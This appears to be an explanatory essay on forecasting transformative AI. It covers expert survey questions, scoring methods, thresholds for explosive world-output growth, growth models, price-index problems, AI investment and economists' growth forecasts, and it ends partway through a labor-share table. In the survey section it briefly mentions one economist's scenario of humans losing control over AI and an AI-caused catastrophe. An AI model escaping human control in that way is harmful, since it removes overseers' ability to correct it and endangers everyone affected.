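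The institute replied that it wanted a question it could score. Experts in 2030 may still disagree about which scenario came true, so nobody could grade a plain statement of belief about AI progress. Votes can be counted, and the institute can pay the forecasters who came closest to the count. Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and a leader of LEAP, gave the example of Bob, a stubborn panelist who will call progress rapid no matter what happens. Bob's opinion carries little information, but he may still predict his colleagues' votes well, and researchers can reward him for it.

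This is a good reason to include the voting question, but not to leave out the direct one. titotal proposes asking panelists both for their own probability of rapid progress and for a prediction about the vote. The institute could score the vote prediction, and the difference between the two answers would show how far panelists trust one another's judgment. The main drawback is a slightly longer survey.

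The Forecasting Research Institute has also used the scenarios without asking panelists to predict a vote. In *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* (2026), panelists estimate outcomes such as life expectancy under slow and rapid progress. These outcomes can be measured, but someone still has to decide which scenario came true before the forecasts can be scored.

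### A majority vote on AGI

In its April and May 2026 survey, the institute asked about a different kind of vote, this one on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists, and estimated when this would happen if it does.

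The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation that is not mainly physical. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority will agree before 2100. If it happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

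A majority either forms or does not, so these answers are clearly probabilities, not vote shares. The dates are easy to misread because they assume that the vote succeeds. If we treat the medians as the views of one person, the overall chance of a majority by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and it does not reach 50% until sometime between 2050 and 2065.

The definition could also cause disputes. A footnote in the institute's summary describes AGI as a commercial system that beats the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, and sets no limit on cost. A system better than nine out of ten lawyers, but worse than the best one, might meet the main definition but not the footnote's. Both versions exclude systems that are not for sale. If a laboratory built a system this capable and used it for its own research without selling it, the panelists should, strictly speaking,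 still vote no. That period of internal use may matter most for decisions about alignment.

Polling a panel for up to 74 years would also be difficult in practice. The experts who answered the first survey were 37 years old on average, so nearly all the voters in 2099 would be people who have not yet joined.

### Scoring forecasters against one another

Forecasters are unlikely to want to wait until 2100 for a prize. Murphy and colleagues prefer to settle questions with data or independent research, and where data are missing they plan to use the panel's best estimates on the settlement date. They also planned to explore *intersubjective* methods, which score forecasters by comparing their answers with other people's, but they did not use these to settle any question in the first three surveys.

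In one of these methods, reciprocal scoring, the organizers divide forecasters into groups and ask each person to predict another group's median forecast. If the other group's median for the AGI question is 80%, someone who predicted 75% earns more than someone who predicted 30%, and the organizers can pay them both the same week. The organizers hope that people will think carefully about the question itself, because that is the best way to guess what other careful people will conclude.

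Another method, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, could reward honest votes. Without such a reward, a panelist who in 2025 forecast a large vote for "rapid" would have a small incentive to vote that way in 2030. Under Prelec's method, each person gives an answer and also predicts how common each answer will be. People earn points if their answer is more common than the group predicted and lose points if it is less common. If the group predicted 23% of votes for "rapid" and the real share was 40%, those who chose it would receive about ln(0.40 / 0.23) = 0.55 points. This favors honesty because people tend to think their own opinion is more common than others think it is, so each person should expect their real opinion to be more common than the group predicts.

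These methods work poorly when the whole group shares an error. Reciprocal scoring can penalize a forecaster who knows something the others do not. On LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize Problems, a panelist who matched the median of 10% would have earned almost the highest possible reciprocal score, while one who said 60% would have earned a poor score. If the institute counts the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released in November 2026, more than a year after the survey, the 60% forecast will score better than the 10% forecast when both are scored against events.

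## Thresholds for the growth of world output

Economic growth can be measured without asking experts to vote. National agencies estimate what each country produces, and organizations such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF) combine the estimates into a figure for the world. A forecaster can therefore choose a growth rate in advance, define anything above it as transformative, and later compare it with the published figure.

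In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as software that makes the world economy grow ten times as fast. This definition puts a number on Karnofsky's comparison with the industrial revolution, which raised growth roughly tenfold. Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* restates the definition as growth in gross world product (GWP) of about 20–30% a year. Other forecasters use a single threshold of 30% and call growth above it *explosive*.

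The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a threshold to separate a slow AI "takeoff" from a fast one, where takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. The research group AI Impacts quotes his definition, under which takeoff is slow if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

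To compare growth rates with doublings, we need a conversion. Output that grows at a yearly rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years:

| Growth per year | Time to double | Output after ten years, as a multiple of today's |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (about the present rate) | 23 years | 1.3 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 |
| 19% | 4 years | 5.7 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 |

A four-year doubling therefore requires growth of about 19% a year, just below Cotra's range. But Christiano's test depends on the order of events, so even AI that improves steadily can fail it. A reply to the essay *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example. Suppose people produce $100 trillion a year, AI can do any of the same work, and AI's output triples every year. When AI's output reaches $100 trillion, the total is $200 trillion. A year later, AI produces $300 trillion and the total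 is $400 trillion, which is the first one-year doubling. In the four years before that year, the total rose from about $101 trillion to $200 trillion, just short of doubling. Ordinary growth in what people produce would complete the doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow.

If AI's output instead grows tenfold every year, world output first doubles within a single year when AI's output goes from $12.5 trillion to $125 trillion. World output had risen by only about an eighth over the previous four years, so this takeoff counts as fast, even though AI's output grew by the same factor every year. Under these assumptions, whether a takeoff counts as fast depends mostly on whether AI's output more than triples each year.

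### An acceleration that need not happen

Cotra's definition requires the software to bring a tenfold acceleration if people use it everywhere it would be profitable, a condition that the restatement leaves out. This makes the definition counterfactual, because it depends on how fast the economy would grow in circumstances that may never occur.

Suppose that in 2035 an AI system could do nearly all office work cheaply, but licensing laws keep it out of medicine and law, and most firms are still reorganizing. World output grows by 6%. The system may still be transformative by Cotra's definition, because growth might have reached 30% with full use. To find out, someone would have to model an economy that nobody has observed, and the result would depend on assumptions about bottlenecks, which economists dispute.

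A later report on takeoff by Open Philanthropy uses the same kind of condition and shows how large the gap between AI's potential and actual economic gains could be. World output is about $100 trillion a year, and about half of it goes to workers. An AI that could automate a fifth of their work would be worth about $10 trillion a year if firms deployed it wherever it was profitable. If they deployed it for only a tenth of that work, the gain would be about $1 trillion, and no agency publishes a figure for the other $9 trillion.

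The condition is there because people worried about dangerous AI want to know when a system is powerful enough to remake the economy, whether or not regulators have let it do so. Cotra's version could therefore apply years before growth accelerates, but no published statistic can show whether a forecast that uses it was correct.

Even without the condition, if growth reached 30% through a combination of AI, cheap solar power and new robots, people could disagree about whether AI had made the economy grow ten times as fast. Forecasting questions usually avoid this problem by covering only the growth rate.

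### The wording of a question on world output

The question *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%* appears on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on forecasts. Traders have given a 25% chance that this will happen in at least one year before 2035. The question's creator wrote unusually detailed rules for a site of this kind.

The answer is yes if output in some year, adjusted for inflation, exceeds 130% of the highest output in any earlier year. Measuring from the previous peak avoids counting recovery from a slump as growth. In 2021, for example, the world economy was recovering from the pandemic, and a participant in the discussion estimated that year's growth at only 2.6% when measured from the previous peak.

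The creator names the World Bank, the IMF and the United Nations as the main sources, and allows any "alternative highly credible institution". A figure above the threshold from any one of these is enough for a yes. This provides a fallback if a source disappears, but makes a yes more likely when the sources disagree.

Institutions could disagree a good deal about world growth. To add up countries' outputs, statisticians have to convert them into a common unit, and the question's creator does not choose a method. Conversion at market exchange rates gives rich countries more weight. Conversion at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for a dollar buying more in some countries than in others, gives more weight to countries such as India. Suppose rich countries produce 60% of world output at market exchange rates and 40% at purchasing power parity, and that their economies grow by 50% while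 the rest of the world grows by 5%. World growth is then 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 5 = 32% at market exchange rates but only 23% at purchasing power parity, so one institution's figures would support answering yes and another's would support answering no.

The rules also have no cutoff for revisions, although figures for 2034 will first appear in 2035 and statisticians will keep revising them for years. The creator reserves the right to exclude figures that seem unreliable. A close case would therefore depend on one person's judgment, but most cases would probably be clear because the threshold is ten times the present growth rate.

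Even questions with good rules can attract inconsistent forecasts. On Metaculus, another forecasting site, the page for *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) lists a related forecast with a median date of 2055 for the first year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by 30%. This implies a chance of at least one in two that it happens this century. But in Metaculus' *What will the maximum world real GDP growth in percentage points be*, the median forecast for growth in the century's fastest year is 11.3%, with a range of 7.2% to 28.9%. If that range covers the middle half of the forecasts, as such ranges on the site normally do, the chance of 30% growth is below one in four.

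The conflict could arise because different people answered the two questions, 114 for one and 52 for the other. The wording could also explain it, since asking when 30% growth will occur might lead people to take such growth more seriously. Either way, being able to score a forecast decades later does little to prevent inconsistent answers now.

### Machines that build machines

Standard economic models easily produce explosive growth once machines can do all the work. Trammell and Korinek (2023) bring these models into a single framework in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*.

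In today's economy, production requires both workers and machines. A haulage company that buys another truck gains almost nothing unless it also hires another driver. Savings can pay for more trucks but can't increase the number of workers, so the supply of labor limits growth. Rich countries have kept growing since the industrial revolution mainly because technology has made each worker about 2% more productive each year.

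If machines could replace workers completely, output would be

*Y* = *AK* + *BL*

where *K* is the stock of machines, *L* is the number of workers, and *A* and *B* are what a machine and a worker each produce in a year. If we measure output in machines, *A* is the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year. Suppose *A* is 1, the owners invest 40% of output in new machines, and 10% of machines wear out each year. The stock then grows by 0.4 × 1 − 0.1 = 30% a year. As machines come to dominate output, the whole economy approaches the same growth rate, and the labor share falls toward zero.

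This growth requires no new inventions. If technology also improves, so that *A* rises, the growth rate keeps rising. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026) uses an example from biology to suggest how high *A* could go. An octopus can produce some 250,000 offspring in a year, so matter can evidently copy itself very quickly.

Factories in the near future would be much slower. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* compares robots with other products and finds that output of established types of robot might double every 10 to 16 months. New factories usually take 10 to 12 months to build in China and more than two years in most Western countries. The supply of high-precision reducers, a type of gear, currently limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times the present number. If output doubled every 10 to 16 months, manufacturers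 would reach this limit in about four to seven years. These estimates describe robots that an ordinary economy builds with human help, so they are weak evidence about robots that build each other. But even if output doubled only every 16 months, it would grow 68% a year.

### Research without researchers

AI might also automate research and development while people still do most other work. Whether this alone would make growth explode depends on two opposing effects. More researchers find more ideas, though some of them duplicate each other's work. And as technology advances, the remaining ideas become harder to find. A common model combines the two:

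growth rate of technology ∝ (researchers)^*λ* / (level of technology)^*β*

A higher *λ* (lambda) means that additional researchers help more, and a higher *β* (beta) means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. While the researchers are human, technology can grow steadily only if the number of researchers does too. Technology then grows at *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of the number of researchers. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of about 1/3 for this ratio across the economy, so 1% growth in technology requires 3% growth in the number of researchers.

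If machines do the research, better technology raises output, higher output pays for more machines, and more machines improve technology. In the version of the model where people still do the production, this loop speeds up by itself only if *λ*/*β* is greater than 1. If the ratio is 1/3, ideas get harder to find faster than the economy can add artificial researchers, and growth eventually slows if the population is constant.

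But 1/3 may be too low for AI. Part of the apparent fall in research productivity could come from hiring less able researchers as the profession expands. An AI laboratory can avoid this problem by copying its best model. With a correction for this effect, the estimated ratio is about 3/5. Progress in semiconductors implies a ratio of about 5, if the industry did not benefit from research elsewhere. Estimates for AI software are also above 1. An economy whose growth depended mainly on chips and software could therefore accelerate sharply.

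Even at 1/3, growth could accelerate temporarily. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million artificial researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The computing power of these chips has doubled roughly every ten months. A few years of such research might be enough to automate production too, and machines could then build more machines. As Trammell and Korinek point out, the acceleration would fade if machines did only the research, but it might become permanent because it brings full automation closer.

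### What could hold growth down

The case for explosive growth is strongest when machines can do everything. Suppose instead that AI does 90% of the tasks in the economy almost for free, but every product also needs the remaining 10%, which only people can do. If all the workers move to those tasks, each task gets ten times as much labor as before, so output can rise at most tenfold. A tenfold rise is growth of 26% a year if it takes 10 years, or 8% a year if it takes 30. Afterwards growth returns to its old pace unless AI takes over more tasks.

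As long as there are enough machines, output in this example doubles whenever the share of tasks that need people halves. For output to grow 3% a year, this share has to halve every 23 years, and for output to double every four years, it has to halve every four years. Rapid partial automation can therefore push growth above a threshold for a while, but a few tasks that are hard to automate can end the boom. People also keep inventing new tasks, which delays full automation. Trammell and Korinek reply that if machines eventually match every underlying human ability, they will be able to do the new tasks too.

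Natural resources are another possible limit, since robots cannot manufacture land. Trammell and Korinek doubt that this would constrain growth soon, because natural resources receive less than 5% of income and sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as humanity uses it. They model land as an input that other inputs can partly replace, with a 5% share of income. If machines take over all of the other 95%, steady output growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by 0.05. With today's capital share of about 33%, the divisor is 0.67. If technology progresses by 1% a year, growth would therefore rise from 1.5% to 20%. Land would stop growth from accelerating without limit, but the economy would still reach Cotra's range. If nothing could replace land or energy, however, growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people learned to use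 them more efficiently.

Research may have bottlenecks of its own. Some experiments have to follow one another, and adding more artificial scientists does not speed up processes such as the growth of a tree. Artificial scientists may also need information that only real economic activity provides, such as how a new material holds up in millions of buildings. Competition could weaken the incentive to invent, because a firm gains little from a breakthrough if a rival will soon surpass it. Governments can also slow adoption, as they have with nuclear power.

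The likelihood of explosive growth depends mainly on whether AI will replace almost all labor, and on how long the last few percent will take. Moll and Imas expect that last part to take long enough to keep growth below 10% for at least a decade. Trammell thinks full automation will probably happen eventually, but gives about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural resources, good governance or the human touch, permanently limits growth before it reaches ten times today's rate. He also gives some probability to slow growth despite full automation, which brings him to even odds that growth never exceeds ten times today's rate. Trammell takes explosive growth very seriously, and his median forecast is close to Cotra's threshold, with enormous uncertainty on both sides.

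### Which prices?

An economy's output includes things as different as haircuts, steel and software, and statisticians need prices to add them together. When one product suddenly becomes cheap, the choice of prices can determine whether growth crosses a threshold.

In a hypothetical economy with only two products, translations and haircuts, each person buys one of each at $90 apiece, so half of all spending goes to translations. AI then cuts the price of a translation to $1, and each person buys ten translations and still one haircut at $90. Spending on translations is now $10 out of $100, or 10%. How much has output grown?

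- **At the old prices**, output per person was worth $90 + $90 = $180 and is now worth 10 × $90 + $90 = $990. It has risen 5.5-fold.
- **At the new prices**, the old output was worth $1 + $90 = $91 and the new output is worth $100. It has risen 1.1-fold.

Both answers are arithmetically correct. However, using the old prices means counting the tenth translation as worth as much as the first, although nobody would have paid $90 for it, while using the new prices means counting even the first translation as worth $1, although people used to pay $90. US statisticians compromise by taking the geometric mean of the two results, √(5.5 × 1.1), which is about 2.5.

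If the change takes ten years, these factors correspond to yearly growth of 18.6%, 0.9% and 9.4%. Growth from the same change is almost fast enough to double output in four years when measured at the old prices, but close to zero at the new ones.

In practice, statisticians calculate growth between neighboring periods and multiply the results, a method called chaining, rather than comparing the first year directly with the tenth. Each product's growth counts in proportion to its share of spending at the time, so measured growth depends on when spending shifts, even if people start and finish with the same goods. If spending on translations drops to 10% of the total almost immediately, most of the tenfold increase gets a weight of 10%, and measured output rises by a factor of about 10^0.1, or 1.3. If the share stays at 50% until near the end, the factor is about 10^0.5, or 3.2.

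Trammell argues that this is a deep problem with real GDP that better data cannot fix. It disappears only if everyone has the same tastes and divides their spending the same way however rich they become, but people buy different things as they get richer. In one of Trammell's examples, an economy produces only food, and output grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents string quartets, whose supply grows by 1% a year. People have just as much food as they would have had otherwise, and music too. But as they fill up on food, they spend a larger share of their money on music, and measured growth falls from 5% toward 1%.

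An economy full of AI could repeat this pattern indefinitely. Robots might make every existing product almost free, while people spend their money on new products that are still scarce. The supply of everything people buy today would grow explosively, yet GDP might grow no faster than it does now. Trammell considers this entirely possible but not certain, because robots might also speed up the supply of the new products.

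Valuing everything at today's prices would not solve the problem. If someone turned the oceans into orange juice, output at today's prices would be enormous, but most people would just have more orange juice than they could drink. A question about 30% growth therefore needs to specify the price index as well as the agency, and its writer should expect the official method to put little weight on whatever AI makes cheapest.

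### Growth from building data centers

Current growth is far below all of the thresholds. World growth of 3.1% would have to rise sixfold to produce a four-year doubling. The United States grew at an above-average rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, but its growth has often been that high for a single quarter. Productivity may be a clearer sign of AI's effects, since it measures output per hour of work and doesn't rise just because more people have jobs. Trammell and Korinek, reviewing evidence up to 2025, found no general acceleration in growth and only modest productivity gains from language models. Long-run growth in rich countries is about 2% a year.

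GDP is already higher because of AI, but for a reason that has little to do with what AI can do. A country's GDP includes investment, so a new data center counts when the company builds it, even if it never runs a useful program. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, add up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle:

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
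|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, $ billion | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| Compared with US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

The percentages are approximate because they compare the companies' worldwide spending with the output of one country, and some of the money goes to warehouses and offices. But the increase is very large. At the peak of the telecommunications boom in the late 1990s, investment in that industry reached about 1.5% of US GDP. Wachter and Wachter report that AI investment accounted for about a fifth (roughly 0.4 percentage points) of the 2.2% growth in US output over the year to the fourth quarter of 2025.

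This contribution depends on spending rising each year. An increase from $755 billion to $1,090 billion would equal about 1% of US GDP, so it could add up to a percentage point to growth in 2027. If the companies spent $755 billion again, they would add nothing to growth, though they would be building as many data centers as the year before. If they returned to the 2025 level, they would subtract more than a point from growth, even if AI were improving faster than ever.

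The actual effect on American output is smaller, because many of the chips come from abroad and statisticians subtract imports. If a company spends $10 billion on a data center in Texas, including $6 billion on chips from Taiwan, investment rises by $10 billion and imports by $6 billion, so US GDP rises by $4 billion.

Wachter and Wachter also use the investment as evidence about the future, reasoning that these companies would not spend so much unless they expected AI to become far more productive. In their model, the companies' planned spending through 2027 makes sense if productivity in the AI sector rises by a factor of about 2.7. If nothing else improves, this adds about 5 percentage points to US output by 2030. Further booms of the same size could raise the additional growth to 58 points. Even this highest case works out to about 12% a year over four years, well short of a four-year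 doubling.

The calculation measures what companies believe, and they could be wrong. In the 1990s, telephone companies laid a lot of cable that nobody used for years. But the companies buying AI chips see their customers' demand and their own unreleased models, so their spending probably contains information that GDP does not yet reflect.

### Late and revised figures

The Bureau of Economic Analysis will revise its 4.3% growth figure again as it receives tax records and fuller surveys. It has already raised the figure from 3.4%. Both figures express quarterly growth as a yearly rate, so the estimate of growth within the quarter rose only from 0.8% to about 1.1%.

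An error of this size would hardly matter in a dispute about 30% growth, but it could make the start of an acceleration hard to detect. A rise from 3% to 4% might be the first sign that AI was changing the economy, but a one-point difference in a single quarter is about the size of an ordinary revision. An observer would probably need several quarters of data to tell the two apart, and would still have to subtract the effect of building data centers.

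The publication delay also becomes more serious as growth speeds up. A figure for a calendar year describes average output over that year, so it is centered on the end of June. If statisticians publish it the following April, it is about nine months out of date. In those nine months, the economy grows by about 2% if annual growth is 3%, by 22% if annual growth is 30%, and by 68% if output doubles every year.

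## What economists expect growth to be if AI becomes very capable

A forecast of explosive growth combines a guess about how capable AI will become with a guess about how much faster an economy with such AI would grow. Someone who expects ordinary growth may doubt either one. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) separated the two by asking people what growth they expected, and what growth they would expect if AI advanced at a given speed. If capability and growth measured the same thing, the growth forecasts in the second case should rise steeply with the assumed capability of the AI.

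### Growth with the AI taken as given

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered five groups: 69 economists, 27 people from the AI industry, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Participants took eight hours on average to complete it, and experts earned $100 an hour. Most of the results combine the industry and policy groups as "AI experts".

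The assumed speeds are LEAP's slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for the end of 2030. Respondents estimated the chance that each scenario would be an expert panel's most common choice in 2030, so these answers are true probabilities. They also forecast US real GDP growth over 2025–2029 and 2045–2049.

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Growth 2045–2049, no scenario assumed | Growth 2045–2049, if progress is rapid |
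|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39% | 47% | 14% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 38% | 46% | 16% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 41% | 41% | 18% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The probabilities are averages and the growth rates are medians. For 2025–2029, every group expected growth of 2.4% or 2.5%, or between 3.3% and 3.7% if progress is rapid. That period is a poor test of AI's effect on growth, because the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, a year after the period ends. By 2045, AI in the rapid scenario, which outperforms people at most work, would have had about 15 years to spread. The median economist still expected growth of only 3.5% in that scenario, compared with 2.0% in the slow scenario, where AI drafts literature reviews.

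The median growth forecast for economists and AI experts together is 4.0%. Only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey, and the economists who did were less experienced and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues gave more weight to the underrepresented groups, which lowered the economists' median from 4.0% to 3.5%, so veteran and North American economists seem to expect less growth from AI.

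The spread around the medians is wide. Economists' typical 80% range for growth in 2045–2049 is 1% to 7% if AI progress is rapid. At least a quarter of the AI experts gave 10% or more as their central forecast.

Along with growth of 3.5%, the economists expected far fewer people to be working. The labor force participation rate is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% at the start of 2025, and the median economist expected it to be 55% by 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with about 59% if it is slow. That four-point difference is around 10 million people. Output per hour would grow by 4% a year in the late 2040s, about twice the recent rate. Unemployment would reach only 6%, because the official rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work.

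Economists also expected wealth to become more concentrated. The richest 10% of US households owned 71% of wealth in 2023. Economists expected that share to reach 75% by 2050 without assuming a scenario, and 80% if AI progress is rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the paper, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, notes that the share last reached 80% in 1939 and that the last ten-year period in which US growth exceeded 3.5% was 1992–2001. The economists were therefore predicting large changes, though all of them have happened before.

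### Why the speed of AI progress explains so little

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about future growth mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance of the forecasts (their average squared distance from the mean) into parts.

Imagine drawing a growth rate from the survey in stages. First, draw whether AI progress is rapid or not. Then draw an economist, and finally draw a growth rate from the range that this economist considers possible in that scenario. The results vary for four reasons, which account for these shares of the variance in economists' forecasts for 2025–2029:

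| | Each economist's own uncertainty | Disagreement among economists |
|---|---|---|
| Growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Differences between scenarios | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance in the growth forecasts comes from individual economists' uncertainty about how fast the economy would grow, even when they were told how good AI would be. Disagreement between economists accounts for a smaller part, and nearly all of it is about growth at a given level of AI rather than the chance of rapid AI progress.

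An invented pair of forecasters in the paper shows how the answer could have come out differently. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% and 2.4%. Their overall expectations are

A: 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4%

B: 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 2.4 = 2.8%

If B adopted A's 40%, B's figure would rise to 3.8%, closing about two-thirds of the gap between them. Most of their disagreement is therefore about AI. This isn't true of the real economists, because they expected rapid AI progress to make little difference to growth.

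The variance between scenarios is *p*(1 − *p*)*d*², where *p* is the chance of rapid progress and *d* is the growth it adds. The economists' answers imply a *p* of 0.14 and a *d* of about 1 percentage point, so this variance is about 0.12, or 5% of a total of 2.2. If they had expected rapid AI progress to add 10 points, this variance would have been about 12, much larger than the variance from all other sources. The finding therefore applies to people who already expect capable AI to have a modest effect on growth. Cunningham could still be right about a wider set of forecasters that includes AI company staff who expect growth of 10% or 30%.

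The method also counts some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. The survey asked for full ranges only for the rapid scenario and for forecasts that assumed no scenario, so Karger and colleagues had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios. Two economists who disagreed about which of the two was more likely would appear to disagree about growth within the merged scenario. The scenarios also stop in 2030. If one economist expected AI to stall after that and another expected it to keep improving for 15 years, their forecasts for 2045–2049 would differ because of AI, but the method would count the difference as economic. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have pictured different AI capabilities under the same scenario, but they infer from the written explanations that this probably mattered little.

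A second sample supports the main result. LEAP's panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February and early March 2026. The median expert gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the original survey. But the median growth forecast for 2045–2049, with no scenario assumed, was 3.0%, close to the original survey's 2.9%.

### A third of the probability on level 9 or higher

A few weeks later, the same panel answered the TRS question. Its experts gave, on average, a 35% chance that AI would rank at least as high as agriculture and the Industrial Revolution by the end of 2040. At first, this seems hard to reconcile with expecting growth of 3%.

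The TRS question doesn't specify a speed of AI progress, so it should be compared with the 3.0% forecast rather than the forecasts for rapid progress. This resolves part of the puzzle. A median also gives little information about unlikely outcomes. For example, someone who sees a 35% chance of 30% growth and a 65% chance of 2.5% growth has a median forecast of 2.5%.

The typical LEAP expert gave only a 10% chance that US output would grow by more than 6% a year in 2045–2049. An expert who also gave a 35% chance to level 9 or higher would have to give at least a 25% chance that AI matters as much as the Industrial Revolution did and growth in that period is still 6% a year or less. This calculation combines an average from one question with medians from another, so a minority with extreme views could account for some of the gap. But many panelists probably do believe that AI could matter that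 much without raising growth above 6%.

Neither growth question covers 2030 to 2044, which includes most of the period in which AI would have to reach level 9. If output grew by 10% a year for those 15 years and then slowed to 3%, it would quadruple without affecting either forecast.

A catastrophe caused by AI could count as level 10 on the TRS, but it would lower growth. Karger and colleagues told respondents to enter −100% if human economic activity ceased, and one economist described a loss of control over AI that would reduce growth to zero. The TRS also counts military and political effects that barely affect GDP.

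The forecasts are therefore compatible, but some of the reasons behind them are hard to reconcile. A panelist might choose level 9 because AI could replace most human labor, but that is when standard growth models most easily produce explosive growth. To expect 3% growth as well, that panelist must assume that a bottleneck lasts into the late 2040s.

### Bottlenecks, or habit

Economists gave several reasons to expect such bottlenecks. Electrification, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity. Power plants and data centers are slow to build, and aging populations and trade wars would hold growth back whatever AI can do. The labor force forecasts are also consistent with bottlenecks, because if 55% of adults are still in the labor force in 2050, many tasks must still need people.

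The other possibility is that the economists relied too heavily on past growth. Karger and colleagues raise this because the survey prominently displayed historical data on the screen where people entered their forecasts. Some economists doubted double-digit growth because no developed country had ever sustained it. That is reasonable evidence about an ordinary decade, but a forecaster in 1700 could have used the same argument to rule out the growth that followed the industrial revolution.

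Moll and Imas's baseline growth rate for the next 10 to 15 years is 4–5%, which is higher than the median economist in the survey expected even under rapid progress. Some of that gap may be due to timing, because they wrote in September 2026, after several more months of progress in AI. They reject the double-digit growth that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others in the industry have predicted.

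Slow adoption seems a good explanation for the 2025–2029 forecasts but a weaker one for 2045–2049. The need to redesign factories and offices delayed the gains from past technologies, but the AI in the rapid scenario could do much of that work itself. Law, politics and people's preference for dealing with other people might still slow adoption, but an economist who expects 3.5% growth has to give these obstacles a lot of weight.

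### What the figures could show by 2030

The two views can be properly tested only if AI becomes very capable. If LEAP's panel chooses the slow scenario in December 2030, ordinary growth will be what both sides would have predicted.

If the panel chooses the rapid scenario, the most informative figures will be AI use at work and output per hour, considered together. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated that generative AI assisted between 1.3% and 5.4% of US work hours in late 2024. Economists expected about 10% by 2030, or 24% under rapid progress. If AI were very capable but usage was still near 10% and productivity growth was ordinary, that would support the argument about slow adoption. If usage passed 24% and productivity growth stayed near 2%, slow adoption would no longer explain the result well, and it would be more likely that tasks AI cannot do were holding output back.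 If usage was high and output per hour was growing well above the 3.2% a year that economists expected under rapid progress, their forecasts would look too low. Growth of 6% or 7%, still rising, would be hard to reconcile with their view.

GDP growth will be a less precise test. US GDP grew about 2.2% in 2025. Economists at JPMorgan, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley expect growth of 2.6% in 2026 and between 1.9% and 2.5% in 2027, according to 金融界's *摩根大通等机构预计2027年美国GDP增速放缓至1.9%至2.5%，AI投资增速预计趋缓* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. If these forecasts are right, growth would have to average about 4.8% in 2028 and 2029 for the 2025–2029 average to reach the 3.3% that economists forecast under rapid progress.

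A recession could also distort the comparison. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) describes a poll that asked macroeconomists when the next US recession would start. The most common answer was 2029 or later, and respondents thought the most likely cause was a collapse in AI spending. Such a recession would make the cautious forecasts look accurate even if they were wrong about AI.

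## Labor share and Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In the models that produce explosive growth, machines replace workers, which changes who receives income as well as how much there is. When a haulage company employs a driver, part of what customers pay for each delivery goes to the driver. If software drives the truck, that money goes to the owners of the truck and the software instead. A falling labor share might therefore be a sign of automation in years when growth still looks ordinary.

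But machines do not always lower the labor share. A driver with a bigger truck moves more goods in a day and may earn more, so workers can keep their share even while companies buy a lot of equipment. The effect depends on how easily machines can replace workers.

### The dividing line at one

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ* (sigma). Suppose labor becomes 1% more expensive relative to machines. If firms respond by using 2% more machines per worker, *σ* is 2. If they use only 0.5% more, *σ* is 0.5. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, use a standard formula that links *σ* to the labor share:

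labor share = (1 − *a*) / ((1 − *a*) + *a* × *k*^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*))

Here *k* is the quantity of machines per worker, which we can set to 1 for today, and *a* is capital's share of income at that level. The formula assumes a competitive economy, in which workers and machines earn what they add to output. If *a* is 40%, more machines change the labor share as follows:

| Machines per worker (today = 1) | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.92 | *σ* = 1 | *σ* = 1.25 | *σ* = 2 |
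|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
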